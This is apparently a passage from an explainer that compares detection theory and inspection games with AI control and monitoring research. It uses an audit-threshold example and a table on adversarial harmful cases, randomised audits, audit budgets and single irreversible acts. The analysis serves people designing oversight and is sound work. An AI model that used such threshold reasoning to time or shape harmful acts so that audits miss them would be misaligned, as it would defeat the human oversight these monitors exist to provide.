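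The number of catches can mislead those managers if audits deter harm. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that their purpose was to get passengers to pay. If inspectors checked everyone, they would collect no fines because everyone would buy a ticket. Likewise, a monitoring team may find little harm because audits deterred it, because there was none to deter, or because the monitor missed it. Planted cases can help rule out missed harm, but they can't show whether audits deterred harm or there was none to deter.

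### What each disagreement changes

The table shows how each disagreement affects the example, where the threshold is 2.58 with 500 audits a day.

| Issue | Detection theory and game theory | AI control and AI monitoring research | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harmful cases | A fixed distribution, or the worst of a defined set | Possibly an adversary's choice | Stays at 2.58, but guaranteed recall is 0.14 if the harmful mean could be as low as 1.5 |
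| Prevalence | An input to the expected-cost rule, or a result of the inspection game | No stable rate for a strategic actor | Stays at 2.58 while reviewers are the limit and harm is rare; 3.34 is enough to deter an actor who would lose four times the possible gain |
| Randomness | Useful for ties and for unpredictable audits | Fixed rules preferred for blocking users who can retry | Mixing 3.09 and 2.33 costs six percentage points of recall |
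| Repeated attempts | Independent chances of detection add up | One irreversible act may be enough | 1.46 for an 85% chance of catching a single act |
| Size of the budget | A result of the costs of misses and audits | A fixed share of cases | 2.17 if a catch is worth 1,000 audits and staffing is unlimited; 2.06 for a 2% share |
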